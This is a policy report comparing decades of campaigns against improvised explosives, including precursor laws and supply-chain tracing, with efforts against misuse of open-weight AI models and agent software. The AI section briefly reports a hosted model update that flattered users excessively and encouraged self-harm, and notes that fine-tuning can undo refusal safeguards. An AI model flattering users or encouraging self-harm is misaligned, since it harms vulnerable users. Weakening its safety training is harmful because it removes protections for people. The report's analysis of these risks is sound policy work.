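# What campaigns against improvised explosives teach about misuse built from commodity AI

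## What are improvised explosives and commodity AI, and why compare them?

An improvised explosive device (IED) is a bomb that someone builds outside a weapons factory, usually from civilian goods and sometimes with military munitions. Commodity AI is artificial intelligence that someone builds from models anyone can download and software anyone can run around them. Governments and armies have been fighting IEDs since the 1970s and have a long record of successes and failures, while efforts against the misuse of downloadable AI are only a few years old. The two technologies are very different, but they pose much the same problem for the authorities, because most people use the parts honestly and the harm comes from what a few people assemble out of them.

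### Improvised explosive devices

The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, defines an IED as a device "placed or fabricated in an improvised manner" that contains destructive, noxious or incendiary chemicals and is meant to destroy, incapacitate, harass or distract. It may include military stores but is normally made from non-military parts. Most IEDs have at least four parts: a power source, a switch, an initiator that sets off the explosion, and a main charge, which is the explosive itself. Some makers add a container, a booster or metal fragments. The main charge can be a military or commercial explosive, the filling of fireworks, or a homemade explosive made from precursors, which are chemicals with lawful uses that can also yield an explosive. None of the four core parts is hard to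 get. Hardware, drug and garden shops and online retailers sell precursors legally.

Such bombs became the main threat to a modern army after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. Part of the reason was the supply of explosives. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2007), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says Iraq had dispersed hundreds of thousands of tons of conventional munitions around the country. The American war plan prioritized a fast march on Baghdad and assumed that Iraqi army units would surrender intact and keep order themselves, which would have included guarding the depots on their bases. That assumption proved wrong, and in May 2003 the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army. Looters emptied many of the depots. In early 2004, reviewers rated most of the 401 sites they examined as having low vulnerability because the sites were already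 abandoned or completely looted. Coalition programmes eventually accounted for more than 417,000 tons of munitions. GAO could only place the remainder somewhere between thousands and millions of tons.

Plentiful explosive is only part of the explanation. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization* (2008) also cites the many simple ways to trigger a bomb without risk to the bomber, and the internet, which spread new tactics quickly. Its main explanation is that IEDs worked against larger and technically superior forces. Wilson's *Improvised Explosive Devices (IEDs) in Iraq and Afghanistan* (2007) attributed to IEDs over 70 per cent of American combat casualties (killed and wounded) in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan. The typical cell behind these attacks had six to eight members, including a financier, a bomb maker, someone to place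 the device, a triggerman, a spotter and often a cameraman, whose videos helped to win supporters.

In Afghanistan, the number of IED events rose from 9,300 in 2009 to 16,000 in 2011, according to testimony in the U.S. Army's *Congress told IEDs will remain 'weapon of choice' for decades*. Nearly 87 per cent of the devices insurgents used against coalition forces contained homemade explosive, much of it made from farm fertiliser. Afghanistan is a better parallel for commodity AI than Iraq because fertiliser is too widespread in a farming country to guard, while the shells looted in Iraq came from a military stockpile that an army could in principle have guarded.

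### Open-weight models, hosted models and agent tooling

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different parts of its input. Setting them is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, so users get the finished model without paying to develop it. Most developers who publish weights do not release their training data or training code, though people often call their models "open source".

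A hosted model stays on its provider's computers. Customers reach it through an app or a programming interface, and the provider can check who they are, watch for misuse, cut off an account or replace the model overnight. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way. It is an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the copies are already on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls releases one-directional because a developer can release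 a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back.

The distinction matters most for safeguards, the measures that developers use to prevent harmful use. These include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring how customers use it. A provider can apply all of them to a hosted model. On a downloaded copy, the filters work only if the user keeps them, and the developer cannot monitor use. The same model can be available both ways. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, can protect its own hosted service for its model GLM-5.2 but cannot control copies running elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

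That leaves refusal training, whose effects are stored in the weights and copied with them. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a chosen set of examples, can weaken those refusals because it changes the weights. It costs a small fraction of the original training, and most people do it for ordinary reasons, such as adapting a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. Tse and colleagues point to evidence that common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safety training by accident. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model.

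This matters because open-weight models are both capable and common. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and estimated that it was a few months behind two leading hosted models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* reports that open-weight models made up more than half of the commercially available models in data to April 2025. Anyone can download the largest models, but running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

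On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs. Agent tooling is the software that lets it act. It connects the model to a browser, a memory, other programs and a place to run code, then feeds the results back so the model can plan its next step. Developers also call this software scaffolding or a harness.

A harmless example is the research assistant in freeCodeCamp's tutorial for programmers, *Build a Personal AI Web Research Agent with Ollama and Qwen*. The reader installs Ollama, a program that runs models on a home computer, and downloads a small version of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When the user types a request, Ollama's search service returns the addresses of five web pages. Two free code libraries fetch the pages and extract the text, Qwen summarizes it, and the program saves the summary to disk. The model runs on a laptop without a dedicated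 graphics chip.

### The problem they share

Almost everybody who wants these parts wants them for something lawful. This is obvious for batteries and garden supplies, and nearly as obvious for AI models. Tse and colleagues list hospitals and companies that need to keep sensitive data on their own premises, safety researchers who need direct access to the weights, and security teams that study software flaws on their own machines. A control on any one part therefore mostly burdens people who intend no harm.

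The suppliers also see very little of how their products are used. A shopkeeper who sells one precursor does not see the switch that the customer bought elsewhere. In the research assistant, Ollama's search service receives the query, but Alibaba and the programmers who wrote the code libraries do not learn that Alibaba's model is summarising web pages. Many open-weight models have also been modified and redistributed several times, often in different countries, and Casper and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to work out who is accountable for harm.

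Substitution is an attacker's switch to another part, method or weapon when one is blocked. The National Academies call it displacement and say attackers can switch from one precursor to another, from homemade explosives to other explosives, or from bombs to an entirely different kind of attack. GAO recounts that bombers in Iraq responded to searches for command wires by switching to garage door openers, mobile phones and the remote controls of toy cars.

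Agent software is often designed so that its parts can be swapped. With Hugging Face's free agent library, documented in *smolagents*, a developer can replace a hosted model with a local one by changing a line or two of code. *Local Agent*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, shows how to build an agent that runs across several frameworks and models. OpenCoworker, the free desktop agent in *Agents on the Desktop*, accepts either a customer's key to a hosted model or a local model that sends nothing off the machine. Switching has some drawbacks, because developers usually tune a model for one harness even when others will run it, as Raschka notes in *Using Local Coding Agents*. Still, it is hard to think of a bomb component that a maker could replace so easily.

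### Three kinds of response

Governments have tried to restrict the parts, to defeat the device and to attack the network.

Restricting parts means imposing bans, licences, registers or reporting duties on components, and guarding the places that store them. European Union rules that took effect in 2014, for example, banned sales of listed precursors to the general public by default, though member states could allow access through licences or registration. The AI counterpart is controlling what developers release, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, releasing a model in stages or offering it only as a hosted service.

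"Defeat the device" is the US military's term for finding, jamming or surviving bombs already in place. The AI counterpart is detecting and blocking a harmful operation as it reaches its target, and limiting the damage. Measures include stronger logins, divided computer networks and offline backups.

"Attack the network" is the military's term for acting against the people who finance, build, supply and place bombs. The AI counterpart is identifying the people behind a harmful operation and stopping them by closing their accounts, seizing their servers or prosecuting them.

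The Pentagon's own scheme differs slightly from this one. The House Armed Services Committee lists the official lines of effort as defeating the device, attacking the network and training the force. Training mostly taught soldiers to recognise bombs and protect themselves, so it serves the same end as defeating the device. The official list omits restricting parts, and that had consequences. GAO read 17 military publications on planning and operations and found none that explicitly treated the security of an enemy's munitions depots as a risk.

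The provider of a hosted model can do a version of all three itself, since it decides who gets access, filters the traffic and bans abusers. Once the weights are public, these jobs fall to different people. The developer can restrict the model only before release. After that, the work falls to the police and to whoever runs the targets.

### What the comparison is good for

The history of IEDs is most useful as a source of mechanisms to look for in AI misuse. One example is jamming, which blocks the radio signal that sets off a bomb. The House Armed Services Committee pointed out that a successful jammer leaves the bomb in place, where it can injure the next people who pass, and that the soldiers it saved may never know it was there. Closing an abuser's account with a hosted model could similarly protect one service while the abuser moves to a downloaded model. That is a guess, but investigators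 can test it by following what banned users do next. They can also test for substitution after a new control by finding out what attackers switched to, how long the switch took and whether the replacement worked as well.

The history cannot supply probabilities, partly because the data are too poor. The National Academies found data on homemade explosives sparse and the terminology inconsistent, and settled for a qualitative analysis. The House Armed Services Committee concluded that the statistics behind the military's claims of success did not accurately reflect its performance. The general who gave Congress the Afghan figures described the rise from 9,300 to 16,000 as 42 per cent, when it is 72. The evidence on AI is no better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete research on whether measures to make society more resilient are effective against AI-related harms.

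Better counts of bombings would not show how likely AI misuse is, because the rate of bombings in an occupied country depended on a war, thousands of motivated fighters and a supply of targets driving past every day. Unlike an explosive, a model is also a file that people can copy without using it up. Estimating the likelihood of a given misuse of AI requires evidence from AI incidents and tests of AI models.

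## Did restricting the chemicals stop the bombs?

Restricting the chemicals did not stop the bombs in Northern Ireland or the European Union, but it made some ingredients harder to buy and led police to some plotters before they could attack. The effect of a control depended mostly on what else a bomb maker could use and whether sellers noticed and reported suspicious purchases.

### Northern Ireland's two farm chemicals

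In May 1972 the British government, which had taken over the running of Northern Ireland that spring, brought the fertiliser ammonium nitrate and the weedkiller sodium chlorate under its explosives law. David Howell, the junior minister in charge, justified the measure to the House of Commons by saying that terrorists had used about 19,000 lb of explosive material in Northern Ireland since January, and that the two chemicals made up about two-thirds of it (Hansard, 1972).

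An earlier control had helped to bring this about. Until then the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group, had built its bombs around gelignite, a commercial blasting explosive that mainly mines and construction firms had reason to buy. The authorities had tightened the rules on selling and handling gelignite, and the army was stopping people who carried it in from the Republic of Ireland. Howell said that these measures were forcing the bombers to use chemicals instead, and Lord Windlesham gave the House of Lords the same explanation a week later (Hansard, 1972). The control did make gelignite harder to get, but the bombers replaced it with products kept in barns and garden sheds all over the province.

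Ministers first had to widen the legal definition of "explosive". The Explosives Act of 1875 covered substances made or used to cause an explosion, which left out fertiliser. The new order added any substance that could serve as an explosive and that the responsible minister thought likely to be used unlawfully as one. Ministers could then add more chemicals by regulation, and Howell expected they might have to.

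From 1 June nobody could make, sell or buy either chemical without a licence. From July, possessing either one without a licence carried up to six months in prison. Officials consulted the police, the agriculture ministry and government forensic scientists about each licence application, and checked whether a safer product would do. Sellers had to record each buyer's name, address and licence number in a register that inspectors could read. The government offered to buy unwanted stocks from farmers. Two Northern Irish MPs complained that the main replacement fertiliser cost about £2 a ton more.

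Nobody in the Commons opposed the order, but hardly anybody expected it to achieve much. The Republic had no such controls yet, though it introduced them later that year, and the government was still considering them for Great Britain. One MP observed that most customs posts on the border closed at about 6 p.m. John Maginnis, the MP for Armagh, said that practically every householder in his area kept the weedkiller.

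Enoch Powell, a Conservative MP, called it "a pathetic order" because people in England could buy the same chemicals and were not making bombs with them. He argued that the cause of the bombing was political, and that the IRA hoped to win because people had lost confidence that Northern Ireland would stay in the United Kingdom. Howell disagreed about the cause, but Powell was right that the supply of a chemical does not explain why anyone wants to bomb a town. Supply does affect what they can build and how easily, and Howell promised no more than that when he described the order as one small contribution among many.

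The results are hard to interpret. The security forces captured 30,623 lb of ammonium nitrate in 1973 and 19,384 lb in 1974, according to Hansard (1975). The 1973 haul outweighed all the explosive material that Howell said terrorists had used in the first five months of 1972, and was about twelve times the weight of Irish-made commercial explosive that the security forces recovered in 1973. So the IRA could still get fertiliser in bulk well after the licensing scheme began. The drop of more than a third in 1974 could mean that less was getting through, the IRA was hiding it better, or soldiers were searching less.

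Merlyn Rees, by then the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, could not estimate how much ammonium nitrate had gone into the bombs that exploded, because bombers often mixed it with commercial explosive. He also could not say where the fertiliser came from, so the government could not tell whether bombers were getting it from licensed farmers and shops or from smugglers bringing it over the border. The two sources would have called for very different remedies.

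The IRA then adapted to the new controls, as it had to those on gelignite. The National Academies concluded that because the authorities had concentrated on individual chemicals, the IRA could change its tactics and still cause as much damage as before. This counts against component controls, since it suggests that switching hardly hindered the bombers in the end. However, the IRA was an unusually capable opponent. Unlike a lone attacker, it had years to experiment and a land border to smuggle across.

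The wording of the rules also left gaps. The 1972 limits applied to fertilisers that contained more than a set proportion of ammonium nitrate. A blend of different granules could fall below the limit as a whole even if some of the granules were above it. In 1996 Northern Ireland amended its order so that the limit applied to every particle. An Irish minister later told the Oireachtas, the Republic's parliament, that his government had considered the same change in 2000 and decided it was unnecessary. The same bag of fertiliser could therefore be legally an explosive in Northern Ireland but an ordinary fertiliser in the Republic. After new concerns about certain imports, the minister asked officials to reconsider the change urgently. He also said that terrorists had been using such fertilisers in both parts of Ireland "for many years".

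Northern Ireland has kept its controls ever since and expanded them beyond the two substances named in the 1972 regulations. The government's current guidance, *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*, took effect on 8 June 2026. It lists fifteen substances in two tiers of restriction and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of six more.

### The European Union's ban, licence or register

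The bombers who attacked London's transport network in 2005 used homemade explosives. The EU responded to such attacks with Regulation 98/2013, which took effect in 2014 and sorted chemicals into two lists. By default, it banned public sales of substances on the first list above set concentrations, but a country could choose to require a licence or a register instead. Substances on the second list stayed on open sale. Sellers had to report suspicious transactions involving either list. Twelve countries banned everything on the first list, eight licensed everything on it, and another eight combined a ban with licences, registers or both.

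The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied its proposal for a stricter law, found that the amount of restricted chemicals on the market had fallen. Some companies had withdrawn products altogether. Even in some countries that issued licences, people who wanted the chemicals had trouble finding them. Some governments also told the Commission that police cases involving precursors had dropped significantly after the law took effect.

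The best single piece of evidence for restricting the chemicals comes from Germany. In 2015 a shop there reported a suspicious purchase of precursors, which helped police stop a planned attack on a cycle race in Frankfurt. The Commission said that reports from sellers had helped prevent attacks in several other cases. These successes came from the reporting duty, which works only when a shop makes or considers a sale, so it can't help where shops don't stock the chemicals.

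However, attackers continued to use restricted chemicals. The Commission found that in a number of cases terrorists had bought them legally, or at least had not needed to steal them. Attackers used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, in Brussels in 2016, and in Manchester and at Parsons Green in London in 2017. The Commission reported that deaths in attacks with explosives rose dramatically in 2015 and 2016, soon after the rules began to apply. This shows that a determined group could get round the rules, but not that the rules failed, because those were also the years of Islamic State's campaign in Europe.

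Some recent attackers bought chemicals by falsely claiming to be professionals. The law restricted sales to the general public but not to professionals, and it never defined a professional. Any company fell outside the definition of the general public, even if it had no business use for the chemical. Shop staff therefore had to judge for themselves who was a professional.

Online sales were another weak point. The law applied to them but did not explicitly say so, and some online sellers did not check who was buying, ask for a licence or register the sale. The perpetrators of one attack used different addresses to order chemicals that were subject only to the reporting duty. Other buyers spread their purchases over time and varied the quantities so that no single order looked odd. Shops that followed the rules lost business to websites that ignored them.

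Registers, which were meant to deter would-be bombers by recording buyers' names, did worst. People who plan to die in their attack do not mind leaving a name, and the Commission reported many cases in which investigators found afterwards that the attackers had signed for their purchases with their real identities. These records, sometimes from several shops, could not help prevent an attack unless the police saw them in time.

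Some buyers got round strict rules at home by going to countries with looser ones, but this did not always keep them from being caught. One member state told the Commission of at least six cases in which people from countries with tighter controls had come there to buy chemicals. Sellers or officials recognised the transactions as suspicious, which led to investigations and arrests.

The Commission also found that terrorists were developing new recipes, at least partly to avoid the restrictions. The law was slow to respond because the Commission could not restrict a substance on its own. It could add substances to the reporting list, and it added three in 2016, but a restriction required a new law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission had asked for the power to restrict substances itself, and the two institutions had refused.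 They had a reason, since every restriction takes a lawful product away from somebody, but bomb makers could switch to a new ingredient while the legislation to restrict it was still pending.

The favourable findings are weak evidence that the restrictions stopped bombs. The fall in police cases comes from only some member states and has no comparison group, and it could mean that there were fewer plotters or that police detected fewer of them. The evidence that the chemicals became scarcer is more convincing because it comes from shops and ordinary customers as well as governments, but scarcity matters only if people making bombs also have trouble getting the chemicals.

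### The stricter rules since 2021

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) replaced the 2013 law and was meant to fix most of these faults. According to EU Reporter's *#SecurityUnion*, it restricted more substances, applied the same rules to online and physical shops, and improved how companies and authorities share information. Countries could no longer use registers as an alternative to a ban. They could still give the public access to some of the restricted chemicals, but only under licence.

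Northern Ireland still follows this EU law, so its guidance shows what the rules mean in practice. Sellers must check that a customer is entitled to buy a restricted substance, and must tell their staff and trade customers about the restrictions. They must report a suspicious transaction, a theft or a significant disappearance within 24 hours. The EU later restricted sulphuric acid, which anyone could buy without a licence under the 2013 law, although the Commission considered it a significant security threat. A member of the public in Northern Ireland now needs a licence for it above one concentration and cannot have it at all above a higher one.

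The EU has not yet said clearly whether the new law worked better. The regulation applied from 1 February 2021, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) gives 2 February 2026 as the deadline for the Commission to evaluate it. The Commission began work on a revision well before then. Europalov's *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a page from a Norwegian service that tracks EU legislation, records a call for evidence in July 2024 and a consultation from March to June 2025. The revision was meant to fix the shortcomings that the evaluation identified, and possibly to cover other dangerous chemicals that attackers could misuse. The Commission was still reviewing the regulation in February 2026, according to its new agenda against terrorism, *ProtectEU* (2026). It does not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

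Terrorism statistics do not show whether the restrictions worked. The same agenda notes that the EU has seen fewer large coordinated attacks, but the number of terrorist incidents of all kinds rose from 57 in 2019 to 120 in 2023 and fell back to 58 in 2024. That total includes arson and stabbings, and it varies too much to isolate the effect of a rule about chemicals. The Commission also reported that unauthorised people could easily obtain powerful professional fireworks. Even a perfect precursor law would leave that source open, because fireworks come under a different law.

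### The United States and the case for a wider list

The National Academies found a different gap in American policy. Several federal agencies regulated the import, manufacture, storage and bulk transport of precursors, but there was very little oversight of retail sales. All of the most worrying chemicals were available online. Manufacturers could not always say how their products reached the shelves. Every producer of ammonium nitrate said it did not supply the companies that make exploding targets for shooters, yet those companies were still obtaining it.

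The committee identified 28 chemicals of concern and ranked them by three equally weighted tests: whether a chemical suited vehicle bombs, smaller bombs that a person carries, or both; whether bombers had used it before; and whether it could serve as a main charge without certain other chemicals. Nine chemicals met every test and went into the top group, ten went into the second and eight into the third. The committee made one exception, adding a tenth chemical to the top group although it had no record of use, because bombers in Iraq had used something very similar and the committee thought the chemical could become a significant threat. It also warned that any lower-ranked chemical could become a priority if bomb makers' habits changed.

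The ranking supports the committee's main argument that controlling a single chemical cannot work when there are this many alternatives. The argument was directed at a rule that the Department of Homeland Security proposed in 2011, following a 2007 law, which would have registered buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate only. The rule was still a proposal when the committee reported in 2018, and it was never completed. The other main federal programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, set security requirements for sites that held large quantities of dangerous chemicals, but Congress let its legal authority lapse in July 2023.

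The committee set out four options for retail sales. The EU had already tried three of them, and its experience gives a fair idea of where each one fails.

| Option | What the seller does | Weakness in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Refuses to sell to the public | Buyers falsely claimed to be professionals |
| Licence | Checks that the buyer holds a licence | Countries set different criteria, and some did not always check criminal records |
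| Register | Records the buyer's identity | Attackers gave their real names, and police often learned of it too late |
| Existing rules plus training, outreach and reporting | Looks out for suspicious customers | Many retailers did not know that they sold precursors |

The committee could not decide which option was clearly best. A stricter option would probably keep chemicals from more attackers, but it would also cost more in lost sales and give attackers more reason to switch to something else. The committee asked for a fuller analysis before any decision and recommended more support for voluntary programmes in the meantime. The FBI, for example, was already visiting suppliers of swimming pools and beauty salons to explain how to recognise a suspicious purchase.

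Two facts in the committee's report weaken the American case for strict controls. A substantial majority of explosives incidents in the country involve commercial explosives, gunpowder or the filling of fireworks, none of which a precursor law covers. The United States had also not suffered a major vehicle bombing since the 1990s, despite its loose retail rules. A country can have plenty of ingredients and few bombs, which is close to what Powell said about England in 1972. A government should therefore be slow to credit a new control when no bomb goes off.

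Some attackers might switch to the knives, guns and vehicles that the committee noted in recent attacks. Whether that counts as a success depends on how much harm the new weapon does. A knife usually kills fewer people than a large bomb, but a lorry driven into a crowd can kill dozens. The committee listed this as a matter for research, along with how hard a material must be to obtain before a terrorist settles for something else. Nobody has good answers to either question, and without them we can't judge whether diverting attackers is worth the effort.

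### What drug makers did to the lists

EU law on drug precursors also works from a list. Companies that trade in listed chemicals have legal duties, but the duties for unlisted chemicals are not binding. Makers of illegal drugs responded by taking substitution a step further, with "designer precursors" that are close chemical relatives of the listed substances. The European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors* explains that these have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation. Bąkowski (2026), in *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, attributes the present system's difficulties partly to its reliance on listing substances one by one.

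The authorities have kept adding chemicals to the list. The EU's drugs agency assessed a batch of new precursors in 2025, and the Commission then put nine of them under control from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026). That is reasonably quick for legislation, but it still gave producers months to use up the old chemicals and find new ones.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a different approach, which would ban designer precursors but exempt legitimate research. Two European Parliament committees backed the plan in November 2026 by 85 votes to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026). They also wanted companies to report suspicious transactions in unlisted chemicals, and wanted online marketplaces to check that sellers have authorisation before a listing appears. A member state could temporarily restrict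 a new substance while the Commission decided, within three months, whether the restriction should apply across the EU. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal in December, according to 24 Orë's *BE-ja shtrëngon kontrollet mbi kimikatet që prodhojnë drogë, ndalohen prekursorët ‘dizajner’* (2026).

Some of this would clearly help with explosives. The power to restrict a substance immediately and debate it afterwards would address the Commission's complaint about the 2013 law, as would the duty on marketplaces. The ban itself would work less well for explosives. When a drug maker designs a chemical to escape the list, almost nobody has a legitimate use for it, so a government can ban it with very little harm to others. But a bomb maker who moves on from a restricted chemical usually picks another ordinary product, as the IRA did when it switched from gelignite to fertiliser. Each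 further restriction of that kind affects more farmers, gardeners and cleaners.

### When a control delays, exposes or merely diverts

A control on components delays an attacker when the alternatives are worse or take time to master. It therefore works best when it covers the likely substitutes together and when the attacker has little help. The need to cover substitutes is the argument for the committee's list of 28 chemicals. Lone actors and small cells carried out most recent attacks in the EU, and almost a third of terrorist suspects in 2024 were under 20. Such people should find it harder than the IRA did to replace a missing ingredient. This is plausible but unproven, because no government has published a measurement of the delay. The advantage may also be shrinking. The Commission noted in 2018 that some recent attackers had received guidance from experienced bomb makers and that instructions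 were spreading online.

The record best supports the idea that buying chemicals can expose a plotter. This happens when a seller sees the purchase, it looks different from ordinary trade, and the police hear about it before the attack. All three happened in the Frankfurt case. The registers failed because the police did not hear in time. In Northern Ireland, a farmer buying fertiliser looked like every other farmer buying it. Restrictions can help because anyone who still asks for a chemical is more noticeable once most of the public has stopped buying it. But if a shop refuses the sale and tells nobody, the customer will probably go to another shop.

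Diversion is likely when a near substitute is on open sale, a neighbouring country has looser rules, or the attacker is content to use another weapon. A control that only diverts attackers can still be of some use. The replacement may be less deadly, and the people who crossed an EU border for their chemicals ran into alert sellers or officials on the other side. But whoever runs the control can mistake diversion for success. Gelignite did become scarce in Northern Ireland, and an official who counted only gelignite would have reported that the restrictions had worked.

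All three outcomes burden lawful users. In 1972 they paid more for fertiliser, and taxpayers funded the buyback of old stock. In Northern Ireland today, a licence costs £100 for the more tightly controlled tier and £35 for the other. The police check each applicant's background, and the authorities may ask for a doctor's report. Licences from Great Britain are not valid in Northern Ireland. A company that sells in several EU countries has to follow different rules in each. These burdens are easiest to justify for products that few honest people need, such as designer precursors or very concentrated versions of household chemicals.

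Requiring sellers to report suspicious purchases is much less of a burden than restricting sales, because it leaves almost all honest customers alone. But it works only if the seller can observe the buyer, and many online shops can't, nor can a website that gives away AI models.

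## How did legally sold parts keep reaching bomb makers across borders?

Legally sold parts kept reaching bomb makers because they changed hands several times, and each seller usually knew only the next buyer. A shop can report a suspicious customer, as the German shop did in 2015, but a factory in India or Romania never meets the person who buys its goods near the Syrian border. The best-documented cases come from the wars against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and against the Taliban in Afghanistan.

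### What 700 captured components revealed

*Tracing the Supply of Components Used in Islamic State IEDs* (2016) describes a 20-month study of bombs that Islamic State was making on an almost industrial scale. Its publisher, Conflict Armament Research, is an independent organisation, partly funded by the European Union, that investigates how weapons reach conflicts. From July 2014 its teams examined more than 700 components that Iraqi and Kurdish forces had captured in battles around towns such as Tikrit, Kirkuk and Kobane. They photographed labels and lot numbers, which identify a production run. Then they asked the manufacturer who had bought that lot, and asked each successive buyer the same question until someone could not or would not answer.

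The investigators traced the goods through 51 companies in 20 countries. They found no evidence that any of these companies or countries had supplied Islamic State directly. Manufacturers sold lawfully to regional distributors, which sold to smaller firms, and the investigators concluded that these small firms were the weakest link. Thirteen of the companies were Turkish, and eight of those resold goods made elsewhere. The goods also moved quickly, with Islamic State using one model of mobile phone in its bombs between one and seven months after distributors lawfully received the phones.

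Most of the parts crossed borders without an export licence. Detonators and detonating cord need one, but licensing did not keep them from bomb makers. Seven Indian companies had made most of the detonators, cord and fuse that investigators examined, and the goods had left India under government licences for firms in Lebanon and Turkey. One Turkish importer said that it sold only to licensed Turkish companies and did not control what those companies did next. The Turkish authorities ignored repeated requests for information. Lebanon replied, but two ministries dated their approval of the import to August and September 2015, months after the investigators had photographed the goods in Syria.

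The teams saw only what Islamic State left behind in places that its enemies recaptured, so the sample excludes the bombs that went off and the workshops nobody found. Many detonators carried no lot number, and several companies never replied. Some of the explosives may not have come through trade at all, since in 2006 one Indian company had sold Syria's defence ministry two million detonators of a type later found in Kobane. The count of 51 therefore covers only the companies that the investigators could identify, and it does not measure how much of the group's supply came by each route.

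### Where one consignment dropped out of sight

The most completely traced shipment was 180 drums of a chemical that food companies use to sterilise cartons. A Belgian company's Dutch subsidiary sent them to Antwerp on 20 February 2014, and three days later they left by ship for Istanbul. The Turkish company that received them had already agreed to sell them to a company of the same name in the United Arab Emirates. On 19 March the Emirati company resold all 180 to a distributor in Erbil, in northern Iraq, and they went there by road from Turkey. By 8 September the distributor had sold 160 drums to a company in Kirkuk and 20 to one in Erbil. The following spring, Iraqi police recovered one of the drums in Tikrit, filled with homemade explosive.

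The records account for every drum up to that last sale, but they stop there because neither Iraqi company answered the investigators' letters. The remedy would depend on what happened to the drum next. An employee may have sold it, fighters may have stolen it, or somebody may have thrown it away empty, since it was serving as a container when the police found it.

Investigators lost other trails much earlier. In October 2014 a Romanian manufacturer sent 792 drums of a metallic paste, normally used in paint, to a Turkish importer. By April 2015 some of the manufacturer's drums were in a captured warehouse in Tikrit where Islamic State had been mixing explosives. The importer said it did not export to Iraq or Syria, and the trail ended there. A second importer, whose paste was in the same warehouse, could not identify the customer that had bought it. A third said it knew of no law requiring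 it to restrict how its customers used the paste.

### What the sellers could have noticed

Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020) reports that investigators had found more than 100 drums of the paste at six explosives sites across central Iraq, all made by one Chinese company within eight months and sold by one Istanbul distributor. The distributor had not recorded which lot went to which customer, but when it went through its customer list, one sale looked odd. In late 2014 or early 2015, a mobile phone dealer in Şanlıurfa, about 50 km from the Syrian border, had ordered six tonnes of paste for roughly $18,000. It was the dealer's only purchase from the distributor.

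The phone dealer's address also appeared on other orders, including one for a small jet engine. An Islamic State weapons specialist used a British company that sold till systems to restaurants to buy the engine from Germany, and asked for delivery to the dealer. One of the brothers who ran the dealership denied ever selling to Islamic State, and the investigators do not accuse the business of wrongdoing. In another case, the co-owner of a fertiliser company and an associate paid nearly $200,000 for 78 tonnes of a food additive on behalf of two Syrian firms. Sacks from those shipments turned up in Islamic State weapons workshops. The co-owner said he knew nothing about the payments.

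The investigators call these family businesses chokepoints, meaning stages in a supply chain with few suppliers and poor substitutes, where controls can be effective. The border traders partly fit this definition, because bulky goods had to pass through a few crossings. A captured Islamic State document describes smugglers bribing Turkish officials at one crossing. It also includes a complaint that the Turks closed the gate to a 125-tonne load of fertiliser after journalists photographed sacks there in April 2015. Publicity and the closure therefore held up at least one large shipment, but photographs from the same month suggest that smugglers were also floating chemicals down a nearby river.

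The warning signs in these cases were a new customer, a very large order, a product unrelated to the buyer's business, a stranger paying the bill and a delivery address near a war. Distributors could see these signs, but manufacturers mostly could not, because they sold to the distributors. Several suppliers working on an aircraft-tracking system for an Islamic State front company did become suspicious and ended their contracts early.

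However, the investigators identified most of these signs after they knew where the goods had ended up. They don't estimate how many honest traders place equally strange orders, so a distributor can't tell how many false alarms the same checks would raise. They also describe their cases as an opportunistic sample. Mistakes can also do damage. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned two men for supplying Islamic State, but the investigators' evidence suggests that the two were relatives of the phone dealers, a cousin and an uncle with the same names.

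### Afghanistan's fertiliser ban

In Afghanistan the main ingredient, ammonium nitrate fertiliser, came largely from one company in one neighbouring country, which should have made the supply much easier to cut. Bomb makers had first used munitions left over from the Soviet war, but by 2009 these accounted for only 20 per cent of the material they used, according to an Afghan official in Terra Daily's *80 pct of bombs in Afghan war made from banned fertiliser*. In January 2010 President Hamid Karzai banned the import, production, transport, use, sale and storage of the fertiliser. Farmers had a month to exchange their stocks for a different one, according to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Jamming the IED Assembly Line* (2011).

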